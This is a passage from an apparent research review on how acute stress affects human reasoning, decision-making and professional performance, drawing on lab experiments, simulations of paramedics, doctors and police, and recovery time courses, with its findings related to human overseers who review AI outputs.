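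The main analysis covers the 27 cortisol responders. Over the two sessions they got 79.5% of the problems right (90% of the easy ones and 69% of the hard ones), where guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of cortisol rise over the session (interval 0.3 to 3.1). The correlation between cortisol and type of session implies that the TSST increased this rise by about 1.3 standard deviations, so the stressful session lowered their accuracy by roughly 2 points, or one extra mistake in every 50 problems. This loss is about 0.3 of the standard deviation in accuracy between people, close to the average loss on high-load working-memory tasks.

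Among the responders, stress did about equal harm on hard and easy problems, although Doroc and colleagues had expected it to do more on the hard ones. In the full sample, the harm was concentrated on the hard problems when they measured stress by the total rise in cortisol, but not when they used either of their two other measures.

### Why running out of time matters

Participants used up all 40 seconds on 36% of the problems, and on these their accuracy was 5.7 points lower in the stressful session (interval 1.0 to 10.4). On the problems they answered in time, it was 1.1 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

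Nearly all the loss of accuracy was on problems whose correct answer was yes. When stressed people ran out of time on these problems, their accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than when they answered in time, and not much better than chance. In the calm session, the drop was about 7 points. Among people who had run out of time, higher cortisol was associated with a stronger tendency to answer no.

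This makes sense given how people search for an answer. Suppose someone can normally try 20 selections in 40 seconds, but stress scatters their attention and they manage only 18. If the tenth selection works, they find it anyway. If the nineteenth works, they still find it a few seconds later when time is unlimited, but with a 40-second limit they have to guess, and they will tend to guess no. In Eysenck's terms, the time limit turns a loss of efficiency into a loss of effectiveness, which here means wrong answers. An overseer looking for an error in a long argument is in a similar position, because one error is enough to settle the matter, but a search cut off by a deadline may have missed it.

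This explanation is tentative because Doroc and colleagues did not preregister the study and looked at time-outs only after noticing a pattern in the data. Everyone also had the same 40 seconds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the limit from the effect of difficulty. People run out of time on the problems they find hardest, and stress might do more harm on those problems even without a time limit. Testing this would require giving people the same problems with and without a limit.

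The simple comparisons of timed-out problems also treat about 1,400 answers from only 27 people as independent, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. But a model that allowed for differences between people gave a similar result. In that model, each standard deviation increase in cortisol went with a loss of 4.5 points on timed-out problems and 0.7 on the rest.

The eye-tracking data suggest a possible mechanism. When stressed participants ran out of time, they had looked at slightly more of the items and spent less time on each look. Doroc and colleagues call this tentative because they lost a third of the eye-tracking data and the results depended on which session came first. They also cite an earlier study in which healthy people took methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine, stimulants that raise dopamine, cortisol and noradrenaline. On these drugs, people spent longer on knapsack problems,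 did worse and searched in a more scattered way.

Stress seemed to harm mainly people who had scored above the median in the calm session. This would worry an AI developer who recruits very able overseers, but the finding is probably weaker than it looks. As in the threat-of-shock experiments by Shackman and colleagues, lucky scores in the calm session probably account for part of it.

### Answering before considering every option

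In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether stress makes people stop looking at possible answers too early, which can lead to a wrong answer. He gave 101 students decision problems on a computer, each with several possible answers, and recorded which answers they looked at and in what order. Some students were threatened with electric shocks and others were not. There was no time limit.

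The threatened students more often answered before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Having control over the threat made no difference. How students searched was also correlated with how often they were right, but this may be because weaker students both search and answer badly. The evidence that the threat affected how students searched is stronger, because it comes from a comparison of experimental groups. The task had no time limit, so time pressure from the task cannot explain this effect. But the threatened students may simply have wanted to finish the session sooner, as they might with any unpleasant task.

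Margittai, Nave and colleagues (2016), in *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking*, studied a related kind of haste using a three-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. This is the set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers on which students anxious about mathematics did badly. Each of 83 men took a placebo, 20 milligrams of cortisol, 20 milligrams of yohimbine to raise noradrenaline, or both drugs, the same treatments as in the drug experiment on habits. Neither the men nor the experimenters knew who had taken what, and the men took the test 45 minutes later.

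The 41 men who had taken cortisol scored about half a standard deviation lower than the 42 who had not (p = 0.025). They gave more of the tempting wrong answers but the same share of other wrong answers, whereas mere carelessness should have increased both. Yohimbine had no effect, alone or combined with cortisol.

It is hard to know how far to trust this result, because it depends on three questions per person and any modest effect detected in groups this small will look larger than it is. It also fits poorly with the pooled analysis by Shields and colleagues, in which cortisol taken as a drug had no detectable effect on executive functions. Margittai and colleagues note that tablets can push cortisol above the levels that real stress produces and may not cause any feeling of threat. Yohimbine was the only drug that made the men feel more stressed, and it did not affect their answers.

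### Learning which cards lose

In the Iowa Gambling Task, people repeatedly pick cards from four decks to win play money. Two decks pay large prizes but carry even larger penalties, and the other two pay smaller prizes but make money overall. Players have to find out for themselves which decks are better. The task measures learning more than personal preference, because people who keep choosing the bad decks end up with less money.

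Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Under Stress*, told half of 76 students that they were being filmed and would have to give a speech at the end. All the students then took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and picked 140 cards from good and bad decks while a device tracked their eyes. In the last 20 picks, the unstressed students chose about 17 cards from the good decks and the stressed students about 11, compared with 10 expected by chance. The stressed students also looked at the bad decks for longer and took longer to realise that they were bad. The median score on the reflection test was 1 out of 7 under stress and 4.5 without it.

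These differences are suspiciously large. The gap in the card game is about 1.8 standard deviations, many times larger than the typical effect in this field. This may be partly because the students were still expecting to give the speech and could worry about it throughout, whereas most experiments test people after the stressful event. But the researchers knew who was in which group, and a threatened speech is usually a milder stressor than the speech itself. Another laboratory seems unlikely to find an effect this large.

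In *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues (2022) tested 80 students on the same card game. They made half of them give a speech about their own death, do mental arithmetic in front of judges and put an arm in ice water. Students whose cortisol then rose a lot chose better cards than the unstressed students, while those whose cortisol rose only a little chose about as badly as the unstressed students. Simonovic and colleagues, by contrast, found that stress nearly eliminated learning.

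Across 30 pooled experiments, acute stress reduced performance on learning tasks by a small to medium amount, so the average loss on card games like this one is probably real but much smaller than 1.8. These tasks also differ from oversight, because an overseer usually judges an answer by reading it, without the chance to learn by trial and error within a few minutes.

### Riskier choices

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand published the standard meta-analysis of stress and decisions in 2016. It covers 32 datasets with 1,829 people. Stress moved people towards riskier, more reward-seeking and less advantageous choices by 0.17 standard deviations on average.

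Dreyer and colleagues report that stress increased risky choices by 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks lowered a person's winnings, such as the Iowa Gambling Task. In tasks where risk did not lower winnings on average, the effect was 0.01. Stressed people look slightly worse at working out which option pays, rather than more drawn to risk in general, since a general taste for risk should have appeared in both kinds of task.

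Socially threatening procedures, such as the TSST, had a larger effect (0.19) than purely physical ones, such as ice water (0.09, not significant). These comparisons between groups of studies are rough because the tasks in each group also differ in many other ways. Sex had no clear effect. In studies with social stressors, men tended to take more risks under stress and women fewer, but this difference was just short of significance (p = 0.051).

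Fear works in the opposite direction from stress. Across 68 samples with 9,544 people, those who were more afraid or anxious, whether by temperament or because an experiment made them so, took fewer risks and judged risks to be greater (r = 0.22). The results on stress are therefore not a reliable guide to what a frightened overseer would choose.

### Separating taste from mistakes

Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, argue that much of the research on stress and risk confuses preferences with errors. They list 16 earlier studies that used similar methods. Five found no significant effect and five found more risk taking, at least in some participants or some kinds of bet. Three found more caution, and three found both, depending on timing, sex or the size of the risk. Only two of the 16 accounted for the possibility that stressed people make more mistakes when choosing.

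Mistakes matter because they can look like preferences. Suppose a person goes through a list of ten choices between a safe bet and a risky one. They truly prefer the safe bet in s of them, and click on the wrong option with probability p each time. The expected number of safe choices is

s × (1 − p) + (10 − s) × p

Someone who prefers the safe bet in three of ten choices will pick it three times if they make no mistakes. If they pick the bet they don't prefer a fifth of the time, the expected number rises to 3.8, and they look more cautious. For someone who prefers the safe bet in seven of the ten, the same error rate lowers the expected number to 6.2, and they look bolder. Stress that only made people careless could therefore seem to increase caution in one experiment and risk taking in another, depending on the bets on offer. This could account for some of the contradictions among the 16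 studies.

To estimate errors and risk preferences separately, Parslow and Rose used a list of choices between a safer and a riskier coin toss. The safer toss had the same prizes in every row, while one prize of the riskier toss grew from row to row. A person should switch from the safer to the riskier toss at most once, and switching back is a mistake whatever their taste for risk. The researchers preregistered their predictions and tested 194 people, some of whom had gone through a group version of the TSST. The choices began 35 minutes after the stressor started.

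Stress did not change people's attitude to risk, and a Bayesian analysis substantially supported there being no change. In an exploratory analysis, women seemed slightly more cautious under stress. People with lower cognitive ability made more errors, but stress did not increase their errors more than other people's. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed one of 0.17. The result does make a large effect on preferences unlikely, at least in simple bets with nothing to learn. Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues (2014) had reported in *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* that stress did change risk taking among 75 people, who also received no feedback on their bets.

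### Taking the money now

Impatience is a matter of preference too. In delay discounting tasks, people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Researchers describe their choices with the formula

value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures how quickly a future reward loses its appeal. For someone with k = 0.5 per month, €40 in a month is worth about €27 today, so they would turn down €20 now. For someone with k = 1.5, it is worth €16, and they would take the €20.

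Acute stress does not appear to make people more likely to choose immediate rewards over larger, later ones. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) pooled only experiments that put people under stress and tested them within two hours, which gave 11 studies with 14 separate effects. An older meta-analysis had found a moderate to large effect, which seemed to support the popular idea that stress leads to bad decisions by making people impatient. But most of its studies measured stress by questionnaire, for instance by asking people about hardships in their lives, so they could not show that stress caused the impatience.

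On average, stressed people were 0.18 standard deviations more patient than unstressed people, but the interval ran from 0.57 more patient to 0.20 less (p = 0.32). The type of stressor, the participants' sex and whether the money was real did not matter. This is good evidence against the large effect in the older analysis, but Forbes and colleagues can't rule out a small effect in either direction. Their result also does not cover impatience to finish an unpleasant task, which is the kind most likely to affect an overseer.

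### Results in the other direction

One experiment found that stress improved decisions. Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, put 61 students through a group version of the TSST and had 58 others do a calm version. After a 15-minute wait, all the students took a long test called Adult Decision-Making Competence. Some of its questions have a correct answer, while others check consistency, such as whether people judge an option the same way regardless of whether its benefits or its drawbacks are emphasised. It also tests how accurately people judge the extent of their own knowledge. Low scorers are more likely to have had problems in life, such as a night in jail, even after adjusting for social background.

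The stressed students scored about 6 points higher on a scale where the unstressed group averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15 (p = 0.038). The estimated effect was 0.41 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.79. Stressed students whose cortisol rose more also scored higher, though DHEA, another adrenal hormone, predicted scores more strongly.

This is a single study with a result close to the threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers did not test anyone before the stressor. But if stress lowered scores on this test by 0.2 standard deviations, a study of this size would show a gain of at least 0.41 less than once in a thousand tries. If stress had no effect, a gain that large would occur about twice in a hundred tries. Journals favour surprising results, so the true benefit is probably smaller than 0.41 and may be nil, but stress is unlikely to lower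 scores on this test.

Stress also doesn't seem to make people's choices less consistent. Cettolin, Dalton and colleagues (2019), in *Cortisol meets GARP*, used a rule from economics to test whether a person's choices could all come from one stable set of preferences. Participants divided a budget between a red and a blue account 50 times, at different prices, and a coin toss decided which account paid out.

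Suppose that red points cost 1 and blue points cost 2, and a person spends a budget of 100 on 20 red and 40 blue. Later the prices are swapped, and the same person spends 100 on 40 red and 20 blue. Each time, the other combination would have cost only 80 and offered exactly the same gamble, an even chance of 20 or 40 points. This is a violation because no stable preference can explain both choices. Economists score the pair at 0.8, because the budget would have to shrink by a fifth before the contradiction disappeared. A fully consistent person scores 1.

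In one experiment, 100 people put a hand in ice water or warm water and made their choices 20 minutes later, when cortisol was high. In another, 104 people did the same but started choosing straight away. Stressed people scored 0.95 for consistency in the first experiment and 0.96 in the second, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for unstressed people. In the second experiment, stressed people were slightly more consistent in their first 20 choices (0.99 against 0.97, p = 0.04), but the difference then faded.

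Scores were close to the maximum in every group, so stress had much more room to lower them than to raise them (simulated random choices scored 0.64). Cettolin and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger, and their stressor involved pain without an audience. They mention an earlier study in which memorising something made people worse at reasoning problems but did not make their choices less consistent. If loading working memory does not affect this measure, a modest loss of working memory under stress would not affect it either, and the result is weak evidence about tasks that do depend on memory.

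Acute stress may have little effect on beliefs, too. *The effect of acute stress response on conspiracy theory beliefs* reports an experiment on 115 medical students. The 2024 study's stress procedure, the MAST, raised cortisol substantially but did not make the students more likely to endorse conspiracy theories or to interpret new information in a conspiratorial way.

### What could reconcile the results

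The table gives the main results in standard deviations. Negative values mean that stress or cortisol made people do worse. Except for the competence test, the figures are approximate conversions from the published statistics.

| Study | Task | People analysed | Was a threat still pending? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doroc and colleagues | knapsack problems, 40 seconds each | 27 | no | -0.3 |
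| Margittai and colleagues | tempting wrong answers | 83 | no (tablets) | -0.5 |
| Simonovic and colleagues | learning which decks lose | 76 | yes | -1.8 |
| Shields, Lam and colleagues | decision-making competence | 119 | no | +0.4 |
| Cettolin and colleagues | consistency of choice | 204 | no | +0.1 to +0.2 |

Time limits explain part of the pattern. The knapsack problems had a strict time limit, and the loss was concentrated where the limit took effect. In the first consistency experiment, people spent an average of 41 minutes on 50 choices, or nearly 50 seconds each, and the choices took much less arithmetic than the knapsack problems. The competence test apparently had no time limit either. This suggests that stressed people can usually reach the same answer as unstressed people if nobody hurries them.

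That explanation does not cover Keinan's students, who hurried although they had unlimited time, or the students who were waiting to give a speech. In both experiments, people were still facing the threat while they worked. A pending threat gives people a reason to finish quickly and something to think about other than the question. Once an interview or the ice water is over, they have nothing left to escape and may settle down to the task. The two explanations are compatible, because people who want to escape in effect set their own time limit. But the evidence that a pending threat matters comes from one old experiment and one with implausibly large effects, and the threat of shock often left accuracy on verbal memory tasks unchanged.

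Stress may also affect people differently. In the competence experiment, scores were more spread out under stress than without it, as one would expect if stress helped some students and hurt others. *Decisions Under Distress* describes two states that could produce this split. In a "challenge" state, people find a situation demanding but believe they can cope, and their heart and blood vessels respond efficiently. In a "threat" state, they believe the demands exceed what they can manage, and they want to withdraw. A hostile interview might put some people in a challenge state and others in a threat state, and averaging their scores would hide the opposite effects.

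In *The Effects of psychosocial stress on Social and Non-social Decision-making*, Kluwe-Schiavon (2023) reviewed 27 TSST studies and concluded that the effect on non-social decisions depends on sex, the delay before the test and how anxious people were to begin with. All three are plausible but deserve the same suspicion as the traits proposed to explain the results on habits. Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis did not find a significant role for sex or timing.

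Cortisol is unlikely to explain the differences. A larger rise in cortisol was associated with worse answers on the knapsack problems, but with better scores on the competence test and better choices in Dreyer and colleagues' card game. If the hormone itself impaired judgment, a larger rise should have gone with worse performance on all three.

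## Trained professionals in stressful simulations

Most participants in the experiments so far were students doing a task they had just learned. Overseers would have more practice, which might protect them. To test professionals at their own work, researchers stage emergencies with mannequins, actors or video, so that every participant faces the same event and nobody gets hurt.

### Calculating a dose and diagnosing a patient

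In *Paramedic performance in calculating drug dosages following stressful scenarios* (2005), Vicki LeBlanc and four co-workers had 30 paramedics calculate drug doses in a quiet classroom and again, with comparable problems, straight after treating a simulated patient in a difficult scenario. Accuracy was 58% in the classroom (interval 49 to 67) and 43% after the scenario (37 to 49). Judging from the intervals, the loss was about 0.7 standard deviations, more than twice the average loss on high-load working-memory tasks in the pooled experiments.

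These calculations take several steps. Suppose a patient weighs 70 kg and needs 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram per minute, from a 250 ml bag that contains 400 mg. The patient needs 350 micrograms a minute, or 21,000 an hour. The bag holds 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, so the pump should run at about 13 ml an hour. Anyone who does this mentally has to remember each result while working out the next, and a mistake in the units makes the answer wrong by a factor of 60 or 1,000.

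Neither years of experience nor level of training predicted how much accuracy a paramedic lost. With 30 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to count as significant, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. But even experienced paramedics may have little practice at arithmetic. BestBETs' *Can paramedics’ accurately perform drug calculations?*, a summary of the evidence, describes a test on which 109 paramedics in North Carolina averaged 51.4%. Those paramedics reported that they seldom did such calculations at work.

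Doctors make more diagnostic mistakes when the patient in a written case behaves badly. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2016), in *Why patients’ disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight cases to 74 doctors training in internal medicine. Each case had two versions with the same clinical facts, one describing a difficult patient and the other a neutral one, and every doctor saw half the cases in each version. On a scale from 0 to 1, diagnostic accuracy was 0.41 for difficult patients and 0.51 for neutral ones. The doctors spent about the same time on both versions.

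Mamede and colleagues think that the patient's behaviour took up mental capacity that the doctors needed for the clinical facts. The doctors remembered 29.8% of the clinical findings from the difficult cases and 32.5% from the neutral ones, but they remembered 25.5% of the difficult patients' behaviour and only 17.9% of the neutral patients'. These results support the explanation only weakly, because the difference in clinical findings was small and rudeness is easier to remember than politeness.

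A companion experiment by an overlapping team found a gap of the same size. In *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?*, Schmidt, van Gog and colleagues (2017) tested 63 doctors training in family medicine on six cases. The difficult patients included an aggressive one, one who questioned the doctor's competence and one who acted utterly helpless. Diagnostic accuracy scores were 0.54 for difficult patients and 0.64 for neutral ones. The doctors again spent similar amounts of time on both, so they were not simply rushing to get rid of unpleasant patients.

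### Work practised until it is automatic

Earlier police research suggests that stress may impair communication but not well-rehearsed tactics, according to *Differential Effects of Physiological Arousal Following Acute Stress on Police Officer Performance* (Arble, Daugherty and Arnetz, 2019). Two of the four experiments reviewed in *PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers* (Regehr and LeBlanc, 2017) allow a similar comparison within the same people.

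In one simulation study, 113 police communicators, who answer emergency calls, took a routine simulated call and then a highly emotional one. After the emotional call, they did as well as before at spelling common police words, reciting the radio alphabet and reading a list of words aloud. They did worse, and took longer, on a Stroop-like version of the list, in which they had to name the size of the print instead of reading the word. The emotional call always came second, so practice may have hidden part of the decline.

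In the other experiment, *The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events* (LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues, 2012), 22 advanced-care paramedics treated a mannequin simulating a patient with chest pain, once in calm conditions and once with loud alarms, constant radio noise and an actor who played the patient's distressed partner and challenged their decisions. Experts who watched the videos rated the paramedics' overall performance lower in the stressful case. Scores on a checklist of required actions did not fall significantly (p = 0.12), but a sample of 22 is too small to rule out a decline. The paramedics' written reports of the stressful case also contained more details that had not occurred, but no more omissions. Reporting things that did not happen would be a serious fault in an overseer who has to explain a verdict.

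Stress can impair even very well-practised skills. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which officers' shooting accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.1% when they came under fire. In *Examining the effects of stress on the driving abilities*, 36 paramedic students drove in a simulator before and after a stressful medical scenario. They made no more errors overall afterwards, but failures to stop at a red light or stop sign rose from 7 to 35.

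The table compares the drop in accuracy with the increase in errors.

| Task | Accuracy when calm | Accuracy under stress or with a difficult patient | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting while under fire | 85% | 80% | 34% |
| Calculating drug doses | 58% | 43% | 36% |
| Diagnosis, internal medicine | 51% | 41% | 20% |
| Diagnosis, family medicine | 64% | 54% | 28% |

Errors in calculation and diagnosis rose by two or three times as many percentage points as errors in shooting. But the officers made few errors to begin with, and their errors rose by about the same proportion as the paramedics'. Stress probably does impair tasks that need fresh thinking more, since the communicators showed this pattern too, but practice seems to protect people mostly by making errors rare in the first place.

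Stress can also change the kind of mistake people make. Regehr and LeBlanc cite a study in which anxious police officers were biased towards shooting. An officer with this bias might hit armed suspects as often as before but shoot more people who had surrendered, and a marksmanship score would not show the increase.

Some simulation studies find no harm from stress. Regehr and LeBlanc's review includes 84 police recruits who answered a simulated domestic-violence call. Their anxiety was unrelated to their performance, and those with higher cortisol did slightly better (r = 0.18 and 0.19 on two measures). The reported p-values of 0.05 and 0.04 match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.10 and 0.08, so the apparent benefit may be due to chance. In *Influence of emotions on clinical performance in acute care*, a 2025 review, five of nine simulation studies linked negative emotion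 to poorer performance. *Association between cortisol levels and performance in clinical simulation* lists studies in which stress was associated with better life-support skills or communication.

### Soldiers

Jamro, Kociuba and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Changes in Executive Functions and Attention of Cadets*, randomly chose 32 of 64 Polish cadets to jump from a helicopter at 1,200 metres with a type of parachute they had not used before. In the fourth minute after landing, the jumpers joined numbered circles on paper while alternating between two colours. They took 64.7 seconds on average, compared with 72.6 the day before, while the cadets who had stayed on the ground took 65.1. The jumpers improved more only because they had started slower, so the experiment gives little evidence that the jump helped or harmed their performance, although Jamro and colleagues conclude that stress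 can improve executive functions.

Jamro and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 61 cadets making their first jump. These cadets became worse at learning a route, particularly a complicated one. They were less experienced than the Polish cadets and did a harder task, and either difference could explain the contrasting results.

Survival training produces more extreme stress. In the US course described in *The catecholamine neurotransmitter precursor tyrosine increases anger*, trainees spend several days as mock prisoners and undergo interrogations. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* cites a 37% fall in vigilance, along with worse working memory, after 72 hours of Navy SEAL training. But military exercises like these are poor tests of stress alone, because they typically combine fear with lack of sleep, too little food and exhausting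 physical work. One of the groups in Wisén, Larsson and colleagues' *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?* (2022) had done 48 hours of intense tasks before its mock capture.

### What practice changes

Practice could protect performance from stress in two ways. It could make the event less stressful, so that people's bodies react less. Jamro and colleagues report that parachutists' hormonal response is strongest at the first jump and weaker at the second and third. Or practice could leave the stress unchanged but reduce how much working memory the task needs. A paramedic who has inserted hundreds of breathing tubes no longer has to recall the steps one by one, so there is less for stress to disrupt.

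These two kinds of protection would help an overseer in different circumstances. Someone who has read hundreds of disturbing questions may react less to the next one, but the reasoning each question requires is new and still takes just as much working memory. Checking an answer's format could become automatic, but following an unfamiliar argument could not.

There is little direct evidence that experience reduces the loss of accuracy under stress. *Complex Motor Learning and Police Training* describes a study in which expert officers shot better and controlled their gaze better than novices under high threat. But experts presumably shoot better in calm conditions too, so their higher scores under threat do not show that stress impaired them less. *Impact of a Mobile App on Paramedics’ Perceived and Physiologic Stress Response* cites evidence that stress may impair decisions during resuscitation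 regardless of professional experience.

### Training under pressure

Stress exposure training aims to provide both kinds of protection. *Stress-Activity Mapping* explains the standard scheme, in which trainees learn what stress does to them, then practise techniques for controlling it, and finally do their job under increasingly stressful conditions.

*Facing the fear* describes an experiment by the Dutch researcher Raôul Oudejans in which 17 police officers had three one-hour shooting sessions. Some faced an opponent who fired back with painful soap cartridges, while the others shot at cardboard targets. Before training, both groups shot worse when someone was firing at them. Afterwards, only the officers who had trained on cardboard targets still shot worse under fire. Both groups had the same amount of shooting practice, so the pressure probably made the difference, though the sample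 was very small.

Larger bodies of evidence also show a benefit from pressure training. *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, a 2026 position statement, reports a moderate benefit across 14 studies, ten in sport and four in law enforcement. *Effects of psychological skills training on self-control* reports an average benefit of 0.67 standard deviations across sport, the military and law enforcement. It also reports that the benefits of psychological skills training, a related field, are less consistent in better-designed studies, so 0.67 may be too high.

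Milder interventions have smaller effects. *Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) pooled 44 results from trials that taught people to see stress as useful, and found an average gain of 0.23 in task performance. *The Benefit of Mental Skills Training on Performance and Stress Response* found that the training brought small and mixed gains on cognitive tests among 203 Marines. *Too stressed to think?*, a 2024 review of 22 studies in health care training, found it unclear whether stressful simulations help or hinder learning.

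Most of the evidence for pressure training is about skilled movements such as shooting or throwing. It suggests that people get used to a particular kind of pressure, but it is weak evidence that practising on upsetting questions would make an overseer reason better about new ones.

### Calm people and mild emergencies

People who cannot stand emergencies presumably avoid becoming paramedics, so professionals may be calmer than average even before training. If so, their results would understate how much stress affects an overseer, who did not choose the job for its danger. But a calmer temperament cannot have protected the paramedics much, because they scored 15 points lower under stress than they did in calm conditions.

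These professionals are not obviously resilient either. Among the police communicators, 31% reported symptoms above a common cut-off for post-traumatic stress disorder. Lebedeva and Balakaeva (2021), in *Cognitive performance under stress*, compared 50 fire cadets with 50 civilian students on the Cognitive Reflection Test, exposing some of each group to photos, sounds and videos of emergencies. The cadets averaged 1.4 correct answers and the students 1.2. That difference could easily be due to chance, though a small advantage for the cadets is possible.

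Simulated stress may also be milder than the real thing, and Regehr and LeBlanc acknowledge that simulations cannot reproduce everything that affects real decisions. *Too stressed to think?* includes a study of eight trainee anaesthetists in which simulation was less stressful than the operating theatre. However, Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *A Reasonable Officer*, put 122 police officers through a realistic scenario in which they might have to shoot. The officers' heart rates reached about 150 beats a minute and they experienced tunnel vision, much as officers do in real encounters. Movement also raises the heart rate, so similar heart rates are imperfect evidence of equal fear.

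Simulations are milder than real incidents, but this matters less for an overseer than for a police force, because even a simulated shooting is probably more stressful than a disturbing question on a screen.

### The tasks closest to careful written judgment

Fingerprint examiners compare evidence at a desk, not in an emergency. In *How time pressure and fingerprint complexity affect fingerprint examiners*, 31 examiners made fewer mistakes under time pressure, but in a second experiment time pressure lowered accuracy on the harder prints. That fits the knapsack experiment, in which stress harmed performance mostly when people ran out of time. Evidence on stress itself is more limited. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* calls the findings mixed and describes a study in which experts said that emotional details of a case had affected them.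 This does not establish that their decisions got worse.

In another of Regehr and LeBlanc's experiments, 96 child protection workers interviewed actors playing the mothers of possibly abused children and then filled in their usual risk forms. In the first interview, which they found more stressful, they rated the risk to the child higher when the mother was confrontational. An overseer might likewise judge an answer more dangerous because the question was hostile. The workers were not necessarily mistaken, though, because a parent's aggression may be a real sign of danger.

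Diagnosing written cases is the closest match to an overseer's work. The doctors read a text, applied years of knowledge to an unfamiliar problem and gave an answer that experts could mark as right or wrong. The unpleasantness came from the text itself, not from someone watching through a one-way mirror or shouting. The ten-point loss complicates the idea that emotion does little harm when the question itself causes it. Here the unpleasant content was part of the question but irrelevant to the diagnosis, as an abusive remark would be in a request for a chemistry explanation.

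Both experiments came from one research group and tested doctors still in training, which is a reason for caution in applying the result. Their main measurements also did not include stress or mood, so distress may not have caused the errors. The extra sentences about a patient's rudeness could distract even a reader who felt no distress, though an overseer would face the same distraction.

Schmidt and colleagues also had the doctors go through each case again, listing the findings for and against their first diagnosis and considering alternatives. Average accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.68. The improvement was about the same for difficult and neutral patients, so the review made up for most of the ten-point loss, but the gap between the two groups of patients remained.

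## How long the effects last and what shortens them

The paramedics whose dose-calculation scores fell by 15 points were tested straight after the simulated emergency. Their scores might have recovered an hour later, but that is hard to predict, because people usually feel better well before their cortisol has fallen, and it is unclear whether performance recovers with mood, with cortisol or with neither.

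### The first 80 minutes

Doroc and colleagues took repeated measurements during the sessions in which people solved knapsack problems. The TSST ran from minute 0 to minute 15, and the problems filled roughly the next hour. Participants reported more negative affect in the stressful session than in the calm one at minutes 15 and 25, but the difference was no longer significant at minute 45 or minute 80. Cortisol was higher in the stressful session at minutes 25, 45 and 65, and the researchers took no saliva samples after that. Pupil size gives a rough indication of noradrenaline because pupils widen when people are alert. Pupils were clearly larger in the stressful session only during the first 12 problems, which ended around minute 25.

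Forty-five minutes after the start, the average participant felt normal but still had raised cortisol. Among cortisol responders, the size of the cortisol response was almost unrelated to negative affect (r = 0.08, interval -0.19 to 0.34). Asking people whether they have calmed down is therefore a poor way to judge their cortisol levels.

With 41 participants, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so some unpleasant feeling may have lingered. The puzzles may also have helped people recover by distracting them. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends*, cite evidence that cortisol falls more slowly when experimenters make people go over the event repeatedly. An overseer whose next task concerns the same disturbing subject might therefore recover more slowly than one who moves on to unrelated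 puzzles.

The table puts the three lines side by side, counting from the start of a 15-minute stressor.

| Minutes | Feelings | Hormones | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 25 | worse than normal | noradrenaline falling, cortisol rising | working memory about the same in recent experiments, stopping a response slightly slower |
| 25 to 45 | returning to normal | cortisol near its peak | recall of learned material unchanged or worse, stopping slightly slower |
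| 45 to 80 | normal | cortisol still raised at 65 | stopping very slightly slower, cued switching unchanged |
| 90 to 120 | not measured | cortisol mostly back to normal | very few tests |
| 240 | not measured | slow effects of cortisol under way | working memory better after a cortisol tablet |

The performance column is the least certain. In *Time-dependent effects of acute stress on working memory performance* (2023), Geißler, Friehs and Domes hypothesized that working memory dips twice, in the first 10 minutes after stress and again from about 25 minutes. Later evidence offers little support. In the 2025 experiment by Geissler and colleagues, cortisol rose from 14 minutes after the stress, but the researchers found no effect on working memory. Prefrontal activity during the 3-back task declined slightly more in the stressed group than in the control group, but the difference was marginal.

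A larger experiment also found no early dip. In *Memory under pressure* (2024), 111 people did four memory tasks immediately after the TSST and immediately after a control test. The predicted memory effects did not appear. After the TSST, people were about 16 milliseconds slower on one task and slightly worse at spotting the first target in another. The researchers put these differences down to motivation or to how closely people followed the instructions.

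*Time course of the physiological stress response to an acute stressor* tested people's memory for lists of 15 words that they heard or read. Recall of the last few words depends on working memory, and recall of the first few depends on long-term memory. Immediately after the stressor, working memory improved in people with a rise in salivary amylase, an enzyme that increases with noradrenaline activity. Twenty-five minutes after the stressor began, long-term memory got worse in people whose cortisol rose. Both results come from subgroups that the researchers formed by hormone response, and a short word list is an easy task, so this is weak evidence about how stress affects performance on difficult questions.

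### Whether the loss grows or shrinks

In their 2016 analysis of stress experiments, Shields and colleagues found that working memory got worse the longer researchers waited to test it, the opposite of what the team had expected. Each extra minute after the start of the stressor added 0.006 standard deviations to the loss (p = 0.044). At that rate, a test half an hour later would show a loss 0.18 standard deviations larger, which would nearly double the average effect.

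They attribute the late loss of working memory to inflammation. Stress raises the level of cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another, and these peak after cortisol has peaked and fallen. Cytokines can also impair working memory, so they could explain a late loss. The timing is plausible, since Liu and colleagues describe a study of 21 men in which one cytokine, IL-6, was raised 45 and 105 minutes after the TSST. But similar timing does not establish a connection, and the pooled experiments do not show one.

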